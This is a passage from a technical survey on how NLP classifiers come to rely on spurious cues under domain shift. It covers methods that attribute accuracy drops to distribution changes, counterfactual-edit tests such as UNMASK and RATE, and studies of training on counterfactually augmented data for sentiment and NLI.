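The averages under s are estimated by training a second classifier to tell which domain an input came from. Each training example gets a weight equal to its estimated probability of coming from the new domain, and each new example gets a weight equal to its estimated probability of coming from the training domain. Inputs that are easy to place in one domain therefore get little weight.

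Cai and colleagues trained a model on census records from West Virginia to predict whether a person had a job. Its accuracy fell from 70% there to 61% in Maryland. Their method for dividing up the drop attributed 6.29 percentage points to a changed relation between input and label, with a standard error of about one point, and 0.78 and 1.35 points to familiar and unfamiliar inputs. They had deliberately left out education, which affects employment and differs between the two states. A new model trained in West Virginia with education included scored 70% in Maryland. The method had identified the right kind of problem, but finding the missing variable would have required knowledge of what affects employment.

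The same limitation applies to spurious cues. If the association in the film-review example reverses, the method assigns about 80 of the 90 points to a changed relation between text and label and 5 points to each of the other parts. This is accurate, because a given text now has a different probability of being positive, but it does not identify the site as the reason. Cai and colleagues let the analyst replace X with any feature of the data, including one that involves the label, so an analyst who suspects the site can use the combination of site and verdict. The model's error rate for each combination is the same in both domains, so the method then assigns all 90 points to the change in how common the combinations are.

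Choosing a learned feature can also show why a remedy failed. On satellite images, Cai and colleagues compared ordinary training with DANN, which trains a model to have similar internal features in both domains. For ordinary training, they attributed 7.4 points of lost accuracy to changes in the features and almost none to a changed relation between features and labels. For DANN, the figures were 1.7 and 5.3. DANN made the features more similar across domains, but their relation to the labels changed more, so the total loss was almost the same.

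The method requires inputs that the two domains share, which can be a problem for text. If a classifier can distinguish film reviews from restaurant reviews almost perfectly, the two domains share few inputs to compare. The method also works only for losses averaged over examples, so it cannot explain a fall in worst-group accuracy.

### Assigning a fall to causal mechanisms

In *Why did the Model Fail?*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2022) use a causal graph to decide which changes to consider. The graph splits the joint distribution into factors, or mechanisms, each of which is the distribution of one variable given its direct causes. For a simplified film-review graph in which the verdict affects the site, the factors are P(Y), P(Z | Y) and P(X | Y, Z).

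Let v(C) be the change in average loss if only the mechanisms in the set C took their new form. The effect of changing one mechanism may depend on which others have already changed. Zhang and colleagues therefore use the *Shapley value*, which averages its effect over every possible order of change. For two mechanisms a and b, the share assigned to a is

½ · v({a}) + ½ · [v({a, b}) − v({b})].

The shares add up to the total change in loss. A mechanism gets a share of zero if it has not changed or if its change does not affect the loss, and a negative share if its change lowers the loss. When the film-review association reverses, only P(Z | Y) changes, so it gets all 90 points. P(Y | X) also differs between the domains, but in the graph this is a consequence of the new P(Z | Y).

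To estimate v(C), Zhang and colleagues reweight training examples to imitate a domain in which only the chosen mechanisms have changed. This requires three assumptions:

- the analyst knows the graph and has recorded all its variables;
- the mechanisms can change independently;
- every value a variable takes in the new domain, given its causes, could also occur in the training domain.

An analyst who looks only at the loss still needs the first assumption. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a change in P(Y) in an anti-causal graph raises a model's loss by exactly as much as a change in P(X) in a causal one. If reviewer type causes the association between site and verdict but is unrecorded, a change in P(Z | Y) summarizes the shift without identifying its source.

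Zhang and colleagues tested the method on coloured images of handwritten digits, with colour as the spurious cue. The label was whether the digit was at least 5, with a quarter of the labels flipped at random, and the colour agreed with the label 85% of the time. The log-odds were therefore ±1.10 for the shape and ±1.73 for the colour, so a model that followed the log-odds rule would always predict the label the colour indicated. When they changed how often colour and label agreed, an ordinarily trained model became less accurate, and the method correctly attributed the whole fall to that change. For a model trained to do well on its worst group, the method attributed almost nothing to the change, because that model made little use of colour.

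In a medical case study, Zhang and colleagues used a model trained on intensive-care patients in the Midwest to predict deaths in the southern United States. The model's Brier score, the mean squared error of its predicted probabilities, rose by 0.0366. Their method attributed 0.0108 of this increase, or 29.5%, to patients' ages. They expected age to matter because they had under-represented older patients in the training data. Adding older Midwestern patients reduced the performance gap between the regions by 36.6%.

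That analysis used only 250 patients from the South, and small samples can make the method unreliable. In a separate simulation where the true value for one mechanism was 0.17, the method's typical error was about 0.18 with 1,000 samples and 0.04 with 50,000. Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Cai and colleagues tested their methods on text, where estimating the distribution of whole documents is harder still. But if the cue is known and has only a few values, an analyst can estimate P(Z | Y) by counting, because it involves only the label and the cue.

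### Estimating the fall in advance

If only P(Z | Y) will change, an analyst can calculate the new accuracy from labeled data in the training domain. The model's accuracy within each combination of label and cue stays the same, so

new accuracy = Σ_y Σ_z P(Y = y) · P_new(Z = z | Y = y) · accuracy(y, z).

In the film-review example with the 95% cue, the model is right whenever site and verdict agree and wrong whenever they disagree, so this formula gives the accuracies in the first table. The formula also implies that no shift of this kind can push accuracy below worst-group accuracy. Veitch and colleagues measured the effect of such shifts directly by varying the association in Amazon review test data.

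The forecast's reliability depends on the estimates for rare combinations of cue and label. If the cue agrees with the label 95% of the time, a test set of 1,000 reviews has about 50 in which they disagree, and an observed accuracy of 50% on those reviews has a standard error of 7 percentage points. The analyst must also know the cue in advance and have reason to think that nothing else will change.

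Once a model is in use, correct labels may arrive late or not at all. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) estimates current performance by reproducing the observed shift on older, labeled data. It distinguishes changes in the population from faults in the system that prepares the data. In the film-review example, fewer mentions of site A could mean that reviewers have moved or that a program has started deleting the name. The correct labels would change differently in each case, and repairing the program would help only in the second. In tests on real datasets with simulated faults, distinguishing the two sources generally improved estimates of current performance and the benefit of repairs.

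Monin (2026), in *Prospective Prediction of OOD Degradation from Source-Side Training Dynamics*, looked for early signs that a model's accuracy would fall under a domain shift. He trained small networks on images of digits with a coloured pixel that revealed the label, and throughout training he tested them on images without the pixel. In many runs, accuracy with and without the pixel was similar at first, and a lasting gap opened later. He then tested whether a simple classifier could predict if a gap of more than 5 points would begin within the next 200 training steps, using only measurements from the training domain, such as loss, confidence and the size of weight updates.

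The classifier was 71% to 74% accurate on new runs of the same kind of network, where guessing would score 50%. In runs where no gap appeared, it gave false warnings 3% of the time when it used averages and trends over the last 100 steps, but at least 75% of the time when it used only the latest values. When Monin applied it to a different type of network without retraining, its accuracy fell to 58%, although a version that used only confidence and a related measure of uncertainty kept more of its predictive power. Monin excluded runs in which the gap opened very early, so these figures do not cover networks that adopt the cue almost at once.

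## Editing the text to see whether a model uses a cue

To forecast how far a model's accuracy will fall, an analyst needs to know which cue the model uses. Word counts in the training data can suggest which cues it might use, but they do not show that it uses them. Comparing the model's outputs on texts with and without a cue does not show this either, because those texts may differ in other ways. For example, a film-review classifier that ignores which site a review came from still predicts "positive" more often for site A if more of the reviews there are positive.

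### What an edit measures

A counterfactual edit compares each text with a version of itself, so differences between the reviewers on the two sites drop out. Let Z = 1 if a text contains the cue and Z = 0 if it doesn't, and let p_y(x) be the probability that a model assigns to label y for text x. The average effect of removing the cue is

E[p_y(X(0)) − p_y(X(1)) | Z = 1].

A negative value means that the cue was raising the probability of y. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) point out in *RATE* that adding the cue to texts that lack it gives a second average, which can be quite different.

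When an edited text is used as X(0), the result is the causal effect only if the edit removes the cue and its other changes either don't affect the model or cancel out on average. The edit must also preserve the correct label, because otherwise an accurate model should change its answer. The average applies only to the kinds of text that were successfully edited, and it can be near zero even if the cue raises the probability in some texts and lowers it in others.

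### The steps of UNMASK

*UNMASK*, which Chidaksh Ravuru and Shashank Srivastava published in August 2026, automates the search for cues and the test of whether a model uses them. Ravuru and Srivastava apply it mainly to BERT and RoBERTa models trained on MNLI.

The search started with 5,000 training pairs, balanced across the labels. GPT-4o read them in batches of 40, without the labels, and proposed up to five surface patterns per batch. This produced 625 candidate rules, each written as a line of code that returns true or false for any pair. One rule is true if the premise and hypothesis share more than two words, and another if the hypothesis contains any of 21 negation words. Because the rules are code, a program can count how often a pattern occurs and later check whether an edit has removed it. A second model, Qwen3-32B, compared each rule with the examples it came from, and GPT-4o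 rewrote the faulty ones. Discarding rules that were still faulty and merging near-duplicates left 172.

Ravuru and Srivastava then measured how strongly each rule was associated with each label, using the odds ratio. This is the odds of the label among pairs with the cue, divided by its odds among the other pairs. For the four negation words counted earlier in MNLI, the odds ratio for contradiction is (11,158/3,513) / (57,498/134,006), or about 7.4. They first tested the rules on 70% of the pairs, where a rule had to reach an odds ratio of 1.5 and be statistically significant after a correction for testing many rules at once. It then had to pass again on the remaining 30%. From the rules that passed both tests, they kept the ten that best combined a high odds ratio, wide coverage of the label and accurate prediction of it.

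The next step, counter-evidence screening, uses training pairs that contain the cue but whose correct label differs from the one the cue suggests. If a model treats negation as a sign of contradiction, it should answer "contradiction" more often on these pairs, where that answer is wrong, than on pairs without negation. All ten cues passed. Passing could not establish that the model relies on a cue, because entailed and neutral pairs with negation may resemble contradictions in other ways.

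GPT-4o then rewrote pairs to remove the cue while keeping the relation between the two sentences. The rule's code checked that the cue was gone, and Qwen3-32B labeled the new pair without being shown the intended label. If a check failed, GPT-4o received feedback and could try again, up to three times. If several rules matched a pair, GPT-4o tried to remove all their cues together.

For each accepted edit, Ravuru and Srivastava measured the change in the model's probability for the label associated with the cue. They counted a cue as used if this probability fell by more than 3 percentage points on average and a paired t-test gave p < 0.01.

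### Which MNLI cues passed

The test confirmed nine cues for BERT and six for RoBERTa, and it confirmed the same cues in all three training runs of each model. The mean shifts in the table appear to be for BERT.

| Cue | Label | Odds ratio | Mean shift (points) | Pairs tested | Confirmed for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | Entailment | 3.49 | −15.0 | 106 | Both |
| Shared words exceed 50% of the shorter sentence | Entailment | 3.18 | −13.2 | 188 | Both |
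| Shared words exceed 40% of all distinct words | Entailment | 3.08 | −11.4 | 141 | Both |
| Negation in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.86 | −7.9 | 421 | Both |
| A word such as "never" or "nothing" in only one sentence | Contradiction | 5.58 | −8.6 | 152 | Both |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as the premise | Neutral | 3.26 | −11.1 | 93 | Both |
| "There", "was", "is" or "are" in the premise, "no" or "none" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.39 | −6.8 | 78 | BERT |
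| "And", "but" or "however" in the premise, "never" or "always" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 3.35 | −6.7 | 75 | BERT |
| Absolute words in both sentences, negative in only one | Contradiction | 8.05 | −10.1 | 47 | BERT |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in the premise, "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.01 | −7.4 | 27 | Neither |

The cue with the highest odds ratio failed the test for both models, which Ravuru and Srivastava present as evidence that a strong correlation need not lead to reliance. The general point is sound, but this cue is a poor example of it. Removing the cue lowered the probability of contradiction by 7.4 points, more than for two of the cues that passed, and it failed because only 27 pairs were available. They calculate that a test of that size had a 34% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one observed. BERT may well use the cue,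 although the test did not confirm it.

They also call RoBERTa immune to the three cues confirmed only for BERT. RoBERTa's average shifts on these cues were below 3 points, and the confidence intervals included zero. For the first cue, one RoBERTa run showed no sign of an effect (p = 0.91). The p-values for the other two were 0.10 and 0.17, with 75 and 47 pairs, so a small effect is still possible.

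GPT-4o removed several cues at once, so the shifts do not isolate each cue's contribution. Ravuru and Srivastava treat the shifts as upper bounds, which is right only if the edit removes the whole cue and has no side effects that push the prediction the other way. In one of their examples, the hypothesis said that neither Hindu nor Buddhist temples in Nepal could take the pagoda form because "no one" knew how to build it. GPT-4o's version said that the temples "cannot" take that form because the construction style is "unknown". The code counted four cues as removed, including negation, but the sentence still denies the same thing. A model that responds to negation in general could also respond to "cannot", and the test would then understate its reliance on negation.

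A graduate-level reviewer checked 100 accepted edits and found that 98 had removed the cue and 94 had kept the correct label (45 of 50 for NLI and 49 of 50 for a second task). All five NLI failures were borderline, such as softening "never" to "rarely", and a more lenient reviewer would have passed them. But they all moved the text from entailment or contradiction towards neutral, which can make a model appear to use an entailment or contradiction cue when it doesn't. If a model that ignored the cue lost 50 points of probability on one edit in ten, its average shift would be −5 points, enough to cross the threshold.

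Comparing models partly guards against this, since BERT and RoBERTa received the same edits. If the edits had changed many labels, RoBERTa, which is more accurate on MNLI, should have reacted too. Its shifts on the three BERT-only cues were small, so label drift is unlikely to explain most of BERT's response to them. This comparison doesn't help with the six cues confirmed for both models.

### What the cues contributed to repair

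The rules can also define groups of examples for retraining. For each confirmed cue, Ravuru and Srivastava selected equal numbers of examples for every combination of label and cue, and tried several existing methods on them. The most successful on HANS was a version of *product of experts*, which trains the main model alongside a small model whose only input is which cues are present, so the main model gains less from learning those cues. BERT's accuracy on HANS rose from 52.4% to 65.0%, while its MNLI accuracy fell by no more than 1.2 points. RoBERTa's accuracy on HANS rose from 74.5% to 78.6%.

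BERT achieved much of its gain without UNMASK's way of finding cues. With plain product of experts, it reached 60.5% using the ten single words most strongly associated with the labels and 63.8% using UNMASK's cues. The single-word figure comes from one run, and the results with UNMASK's cues had a standard deviation of 4.1 points across three runs.

The second task used CivilComments, a collection of public comments from news websites that annotators labeled as toxic or not. The annotators also recorded whether a comment mentioned any of eight identities: male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religions, Black and white. Models trained on these comments often treat a mention of an identity as a sign of toxicity. Without using the identity labels, UNMASK found ten cues, and six of these contained words for six of the identities, all except male and female.

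Retraining only the final layer on balanced groups raised BERT's worst-group accuracy across the 16 combinations of identity and label from 59.0% to 71.8%, while its average accuracy fell from 92.6% to 91.0%. RoBERTa's worst-group accuracy rose from 55.7% to 72.1%. Other researchers had reached 70.1% with the same method, using groups based on the annotators' identity labels. The gains depended on the method. With product of experts, BERT reached 66.0% using UNMASK's cues and 69.3% using simple word statistics.

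These results mostly support the groups and the retraining methods, and provide little evidence about the causal test. On CivilComments, all ten cues passed when GPT-4o removed them jointly, but one failed for BERT when it had to be removed alone. Leaving that cue out improved BERT's worst-group accuracy by 1.2 points, which is less than the variation between runs, and had no consistent benefit for RoBERTa.

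On MNLI, retraining BERT's final layer reduced the average shift after edits by 62%, compared with 52% for product of experts. But retraining produced no worthwhile gain on HANS and lowered the MNLI score by 3.4 points, so a smaller response to the edits does not guarantee better performance on new data.

### The zero result for sentiment words

Ravuru and Srivastava also applied the pipeline to BERT models trained to classify sentiment in IMDB film reviews and SST-2, a set of short passages from film reviews. The pipeline selected ten cues for each dataset, nearly all of them groups of sentiment words such as "superb" or "stupid". The average odds ratio was about 5. Thirteen of the 20 cues occurred often enough to test, and none passed. In one training run for each dataset, removing them changed the predicted probability on average by 0.67 points on IMDB and 0.26 on SST-2.

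They offer two incompatible explanations. One is that the models have learned not to use the words. The other is that the words express what the task measures, in which case a good classifier should use them.

The edits cannot show which of these explanations is correct, because GPT-4o had to preserve the sentiment. If it removes "superb" from a favourable review, it must leave or add other praise, so even a classifier that correctly treats "superb" as praise should give almost the same answer as before. Suppose "superb" adds 2 to the log-odds of a positive label. By the log-odds rule, if the rest of the review contributes nothing, removing the word lowers the probability from 88% to 50%. If the rest contributes 5, the probability falls only from 99.9% to 99.3%. The word contributes equally to the log-odds in both reviews, but in the second it would fail UNMASK's test.

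IMDB reviews average 231 tokens, which leaves plenty of other evidence. SST-2 passages average only 19, so there the replacement wording probably matters more.

Another of their experiments suggests that the IMDB model does use this information. When they erased the directions associated with eight sentiment cues from its internal representation, its accuracy fell from 92.1% to 72.2%. The erasure may have removed much more than information about the listed words, so the experiment doesn't measure how much the model relies on any one of them. A better test would be to replace a sentiment word with a neutral one in sentences that contain no other sign of sentiment.

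UNMASK's treatment of insults on CivilComments is hard to reconcile with the second explanation. It counts words such as "idiot" and "stupid" as a spurious cue that the model exploits, with the largest shift of all (−67 points for BERT). Yet these words are part of what makes a comment toxic, much as "superb" is part of what makes a review favourable. The test can show that a prediction changed after an edit, but someone still has to judge whether the model should have used the words.

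### Earlier ways of finding and testing cues

Wang, Sridhar and colleagues (2021) had already interpreted the same kind of stability differently. In *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models*, they replaced words with synonyms and took a stable prediction as a sign that the word was a genuine indicator of the label. By that reasoning, UNMASK's sentiment words would be genuine indicators, and the model could be using all of them.

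The synonym test was the last of three steps. Wang and colleagues first ranked words by attention, the weight a BERT classifier gave each word when computing the representation it used for prediction. They then ran the same classifier on a second dataset and looked for words that ranked high in only one, as "Spielberg" might in film reviews. A word like "great" should matter in both. Because legitimate sentiment words such as "delicious" can also be specific to one kind of review, they used synonyms to distinguish these words from shortcuts. In one kitchen review, replacing "bread" with "loaf" changed the prediction from negative to positive.

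Three annotators judged whether each selected word determined the sentiment of most of the sample sentences containing it. The table gives the share of the top 50 words that they judged to be shortcuts.

| Reviews | Attention alone (%) | After comparing datasets (%) | After the synonym test (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 2 | 4 | 32 |
| Yelp | 18 | 30 | 56 |
| Amazon kitchen products | 78 | 100 | 100 |

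The annotators assessed only the words, so these figures do not show how often the model relied on them. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that attention may misrepresent how a model reaches its prediction. Masking the shortcut words had little effect on accuracy in other domains. For example, a model trained on kitchen reviews rose from 71.5% to 72.8% on SST-2, while one trained on SST-2 fell from 84.3% to 84.1% on electronics reviews.

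In *Which Spurious Correlations Impact Reasoning in NLI Models?*, Chan, Amini and El-Assady (2023) present a dashboard that helps a person look for misleading features that sentence pairs have in common. It picks out pairs that are hard for a model to label and shows similar pairs with a different label. They found that a model inferred "two men" from a premise about wrestlers that did not mention their sex. The dashboard can uncover patterns that a true-or-false rule would miss, but it does not estimate how much a pattern affects the model.

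An experimenter can avoid the difficulty of isolating a natural cue by inserting an artificial one. Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2021), in *Causally Estimating the Sensitivity of Neural NLP Models to Spurious Features*, gave IMDB reviews random labels, 0 or 1, so that nothing in the reviews predicted the label. In a chosen share of the training reviews labeled 1, they then made a visible change, such as replacing letters with digits. A model trained on these data could learn nothing useful except the change. Zhang and colleagues measured its sensitivity on test reviews labeled 1:

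sensitivity = accuracy with the change − accuracy without it.

The random labels make this difference a causal effect. Every model they tested reached the maximum of 1 when all the training reviews labeled 1 contained the change, so they compared models as that share varied from 0.1% to 100%. The resulting scores combine results on a logarithmic scale and can exceed 1. Averaged over eight kinds of change, an older network without pretraining was the most sensitive, with a score of 1.74, compared with 1.67 for BERT and 1.64 for RoBERTa. But the order depended on the cue, and the older network was by far the least sensitive to shuffled words.

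This experiment measures how readily a model learns a cue when there is nothing else to learn. It cannot show whether a finished film-review classifier uses the name of site A. But Zhang and colleagues report that models with higher sensitivity to a change were less robust to it after ordinary training, so the measure may help a developer choose between models. The experiment also requires a change that leaves a recognizable trace, so swapping "he" and "she" would not work, because the result looks like any other text.

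### Edits that change more than the cue

The main objection to counterfactual edits is that an editor, human or machine, rarely changes only one thing. In *CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022), crowd workers rewrote 2,299 restaurant reviews so that the food, service, ambiance or noise became good, bad or unmentioned and everything else stayed the same. The resulting dataset has 15,089 texts. Five other workers labeled each aspect in each text, and in 99% of the edits a majority agreed that the intended aspect had the intended value.

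The rewriting was often extensive, with edit distances clustered around 0.28 and 0.77 on a scale where 0 means identical texts. The labels can show that an edit about food did not change the description of the service, but they cannot rule out changes in length, tone or emphasis.

These aspects are legitimate reasons for a rating, so the relevant comparison is between their effects on readers and on a model. Abraham and colleagues had five workers rate each review from one to five stars and trained BERT to predict the rating. The table shows the average change in rating when an aspect went from bad to good.

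| Aspect | Readers' rating (stars) | BERT's rating (stars) |
|---|---|---|
| Food | +1.84 | +1.90 |
| Service | +0.98 | +1.42 |
| Ambiance | +0.93 | +1.27 |
| Noise | +0.72 | +0.75 |

The order is the same, but BERT reacted more strongly than readers to service and ambiance. The averages may come from different sets of reviews, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

Abraham and colleagues also used the edits to check methods that estimate a concept's effect without rewriting the text. Most did worse than a simple baseline that compared the model's outputs on the original review and on another real review with the desired combination of aspects. The baseline did well here because the four aspects account for much of the overall rating. It would be less reliable for estimating the effect of a website's name, because the analyst may not have recorded important differences between reviewers.

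Side effects are easier to identify when a language model edits the text, because it tends to repeat them. When Reber and colleagues used GPT-4o to edit text for a study of reward models, it corrected spelling mistakes even though they told it to change only the target feature. Preference data alone are not enough to establish whether a reward model uses a cue. *UNMASK* reports that in one set of safety questions, the preferred answer to a request for personal information often contained a refusal phrase, with an odds ratio of 161, but Ravuru and Srivastava did not test whether any reward model relied on the phrase.

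Reber and colleagues correct for the rewriter's habits by rewriting each text twice. Let R be the reward and Re(x, z) a rewrite of text x with the cue set to z. For a text that contains the cue, a single rewrite gives the estimate

R(x) − R(Re(x, 0)).

The double rewrite removes the cue and then puts it back:

R(Re(Re(x, 0), 1)) − R(Re(x, 0)).

For a text without the cue, the rewriter adds it and then removes it. Both texts in the comparison have therefore passed through GPT-4o, so both should have corrected spelling.

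In their test, the cue was whether a film review began with a vowel, which should not affect its reward. They added spelling mistakes only to reviews that began with a vowel. One such review scored −7.6. GPT-4o removed the initial vowel and corrected the spelling, which raised the score to −5.6. The single-rewrite estimate is therefore −2.0, as if the vowel had lowered the score. When GPT-4o restored the vowel, the score stayed at −5.6, so the double-rewrite estimate is zero. Across the dataset, as they added more mistakes, the single-rewrite estimate became increasingly negative, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero.

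The correction is exact under two assumptions. The side effects must have the same distribution whether the rewriter adds or removes the cue, and their effect on the reward must add to the cue's effect without interacting with it. The first assumption can fail for length, because GPT-4o may add facts when it lengthens an answer and delete them when it shortens one. The second fails if a reward model penalizes spelling mistakes more heavily in long answers than in short ones.

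With this method, the effect of length on several leading reward models was much smaller than in a plain comparison of long and short answers. Reber and colleagues conclude that reported length bias may come largely from other differences between those answers. The result depends on what the rewriter does to make an answer longer, and they found no objective standard for judging the quality of a rewrite. Their partial check compares the scores of the original texts with those of the texts rewritten twice. The two sets of scores should have the same distribution if the rewriter changed only the cue, but in their example the distributions differed.

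UNMASK compares each original with a single rewrite, so the shifts it measures include the effects of anything else GPT-4o habitually changes. Putting the cue back with a second rewrite, then comparing the two rewrites, would help remove those effects. It would not solve the problem of cues that carry meaning. If deleting "never" weakens a claim and restoring it makes the claim strong again, the two rewrites still differ in meaning.

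## Training on edited examples

If a model fails because it relies on a cue, training it on edited texts that break the association between cue and label should make it fail less often. An edit that tests for reliance changes the cue and keeps the label, but researchers who edit texts for training have often changed the label and left everything else alone.

### Minimal edits that flip the label

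For *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2019), Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton had crowd workers reverse the sentiment of 2,440 IMDB film reviews. The workers had to keep each review coherent and make no unnecessary changes. One worker changed "one of the worst ever scenes" to "one of the wildest ever scenes" and raised the rating from 3 stars to 8.

A worker who makes a hostile review of a horror film favourable has no reason to delete "horror". The original and edited reviews together therefore contain the word equally often with each label. For any cue Z that the edits leave unchanged,

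P(Y = positive | Z = z) = 1/2 for every z.

The edited reviews, taken alone, reverse the association. If 70% of the original horror reviews are negative, 70% of the edited ones are positive. Testing on edited reviews therefore resembles a domain shift that reverses every association between sentiment and the features the workers left unchanged. The table gives the accuracy of BERT and of a support vector machine (SVM), here a simple classifier that uses weighted word counts.

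| Training reviews | SVM, original test (%) | SVM, edited test (%) | BERT, original test (%) | BERT, edited test (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 original | 80.0 | 51.0 | 87.4 | 82.2 |
| 1,700 edited | 58.3 | 91.2 | 80.4 | 90.8 |
| 1,700 of each | 83.7 | 87.3 | 88.5 | 95.1 |
| 3,400 original | 85.1 | 54.3 | 90.2 | 86.1 |

Some of the improvement on edited reviews may come from familiarity with the workers' style, since BERT could tell edited reviews from originals 77.3% of the time. Results on unedited texts are therefore better evidence. BERT trained on both original and edited reviews scored higher on these than BERT trained on the same number of original reviews alone: 85.1% versus 80.0% on Amazon reviews, 82.9% versus 79.3% on tweets, and 89.4% versus 85.3% on Yelp reviews. Across five types of classifier and these three domains, the edited data helped in 14 of 15 comparisons.

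Kaushik and colleagues also had workers edit pairs from SNLI, changing either the premise or the hypothesis to fit each of the other two labels. The original and edited pairs together made a training set of 8,300 pairs. BERT trained on this set scored 64.6% on pairs with an edited premise, compared with 44.6% after training on 8,300 ordinary pairs. It did slightly worse on ordinary SNLI pairs, scoring 73.5% compared with 77.8%. They did not test these NLI models in a new domain.

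### Noise on the decisive words

In a follow-up, Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, used a linear model to explain why the edits helped. A common cause U affects both the cue Z and the content C, and only the content affects the label:

C = bU + noise, Z = dU + noise, Y = aC + noise.

A regression of Y on C and Z gives the content a weight of a and the cue a weight of zero. If C is measured with error, however, some of the weight moves to the cue. Suppose C and Z each have variance 1 and correlation ρ, and the measurement error has variance τ². The weights are then

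weight on C = a(1 − ρ²) / (1 − ρ² + τ²)

weight on Z = aρτ² / (1 − ρ² + τ²).

With ρ = 0.6 and τ² = 0.64, they are 0.5a and 0.3a. Kaushik and colleagues argue that a network's imperfect representation of a text has an effect similar to measurement error. In their anti-causal version, the model uses the cue even without such error, as the log-odds rule also implies. Editing removes the association in both versions, because the worker sets the content from outside in the causal version, while in the anti-causal version the experimenter sets the label and the worker supplies the text that would have followed from it.

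The linear model also predicts how noise in training texts affects a classifier. Noise in the decisive words should make the classifier rely more on spurious cues and perform worse in new domains, while noise in the other words should make it rely more on the content. To test this, researchers treated the words that workers had edited as decisive, replaced either those words or all the others with random ones, and trained classifiers on the altered texts.

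| Classifier | Words replaced | Change on IMDB (points) | Change on Yelp (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | Decisive | −11 | −28.7 |
| SVM | All others | −10 | +1.5 |
| BERT | Decisive | −18.4 | −31.4 |
| BERT | All others | −16.1 | −13.6 |

The SVM behaved as predicted, but BERT did so only partly, because noise in the other words still made it worse on Yelp. The amount of noise does not explain the difference, since the decisive words make up less of a review than the other words do. It might explain the difference in a parallel NLI experiment, where the researchers kept only pairs with at least ten marked words. In many of these pairs, the marked words outnumbered the rest.

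They also repeated the sentiment experiment with words ranked as important by a model's attention or gradients. The predicted pattern did not appear, which suggests that the workers had identified something these automatic measures did not capture.

### No gain on natural language inference

Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, tested whether training on the edited NLI data improves accuracy in a new domain. They trained RoBERTa on the 8,300 original and edited pairs, on 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs, and on the 1,700 originals alone, then tested each model on MNLI. Adding the edited pairs to the 1,700 originals raised accuracy, but no more than adding the same number of ordinary pairs.

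An edited pair repeats most of the original wording, so it adds less variety than a new one. The set with edits contained 42,500 distinct four-word sequences, compared with 60,200 in the set without edits. If editing a pair takes about as long as writing a new one, Huang and colleagues see no obvious reason to pay for edits as training data.

The edits also made RoBERTa less robust to negation. One test adds "and false is not true" to every MNLI hypothesis, which introduces a negation word without changing the correct label. RoBERTa did worse on this test after training on the set with edits than after training on either of the others.

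*An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) attributes these results to the narrow range of edits. Suppose the premise mentions two children eating pizza, and a worker changes "eating" to "drinking" in the hypothesis "The two children near the lady are eating something". The word "two" now occurs with both labels, so it looks as uninformative as "horror" does in the film reviews. But in another pair, the number of children may determine the answer. A model trained on the edits can learn to ignore genuine evidence that the workers happened to leave unchanged.

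They show the problem in a linear model where the label is 1 or −1 and every feature has unit variance given the label. The genuine features and the cues are equally strong evidence in training, but the cues become independent of the label at test time. Let p be the share of the genuine features' squared mean that belongs to the edited features. Compared with the best model that ignores the cues, the mean squared difference in predictions is

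(1 − p) / (2(1 + p)) after training on the edits, and 1/6 without them.

If workers edit all the genuine features, the difference is zero. If they edit too few, the edits do more harm than good. Joshi and He state that this happens when p is below about 0.77, but their equations imply a threshold of 0.5.

Their experiments with RoBERTa show the same problem. They trained it on 1,400 SNLI pairs in which the only edits were insertions, and compared it with a model trained on 1,400 ordinary pairs.

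| Type of edit in the test | Trained on insertions (%) | Trained on ordinary pairs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 79.3 | 74.9 |
| Replacing a few words | 67.8 | 75.2 |
| Negation | 55.0 | 69.3 |

Training on edits that replaced short phrases, a broader type of edit, transferred better. Adding more types of edit while keeping the number of examples fixed raised accuracy on MNLI. With all types included, edited examples helped on MNLI only when the training set had fewer than about 2,000 examples. They also helped less when the model had more pretraining. BERT scored 60.2% on MNLI after training on the full edited set and 59.7% with ordinary pairs, whereas RoBERTa, which had more pretraining, scored 70.0% and 73.8%.

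The workers' edits also raised the share of hypotheses with a negation word that were labeled contradiction, strengthening the cue they were supposed to weaken. On MNLI pairs that contain negation but are not contradictions, accuracy was 55.7% after training with edits and 63.3% after training on ordinary pairs.

### What the disagreement turns on

The favourable and unfavourable results come from different tests. The original study found gains in new domains for sentiment and on edited pairs for NLI, whereas Huang and colleagues tested NLI in a new domain.

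The task probably matters too. A long film review often expresses an opinion in several places, and a worker has to change most of them to reverse its sentiment, whereas changing a single word can be enough in NLI. Edits to reviews are therefore likely to cover more of the content that determines the label, although none of these studies measured coverage in both tasks.

MNLI is also a poor test of whether breaking a cue's association with the label helps. Negation predicts contradiction in MNLI as it does in SNLI, so a model that stops relying on negation may gain nothing. The test with "and false is not true" is more informative, but the edits had strengthened negation's association with the label. The poor result on that test is to be expected if relying on negation causes errors, so it counts only against this way of collecting edits.

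Later work tries to broaden what models learn from edits. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Improving the Out-Of-Distribution Generalization Capability of Language Models*, also find that models concentrate on the edited features, which they call myopia, and add two training constraints to counter it. *Unlock the Potential of Counterfactually-Augmented Data in Out-Of-Distribution Generalization* (2023) reports that constraints of this kind improve performance in new domains by 1.0% to 5.9%. Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022), in *NeuroCounterfactuals*, drop the requirement that edits be minimal. They use a language model to make larger and more varied changes to a text, and in some settings the resulting texts were better training data for sentiment than human edits.

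### Automatic edits

Manual editing is slow. Workers took about five minutes per review in the original study, so researchers have looked for ways to automate it. Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via Automatically Generated Counterfactuals*, replaced decisive words with their antonyms and reversed the label. To find these words, they:

- trained a classifier and listed the words with the largest weights;
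- looked for pairs of texts with opposite labels that were nearly identical apart from one listed word in each, such as "It was a boring read" and "The book was great and long";
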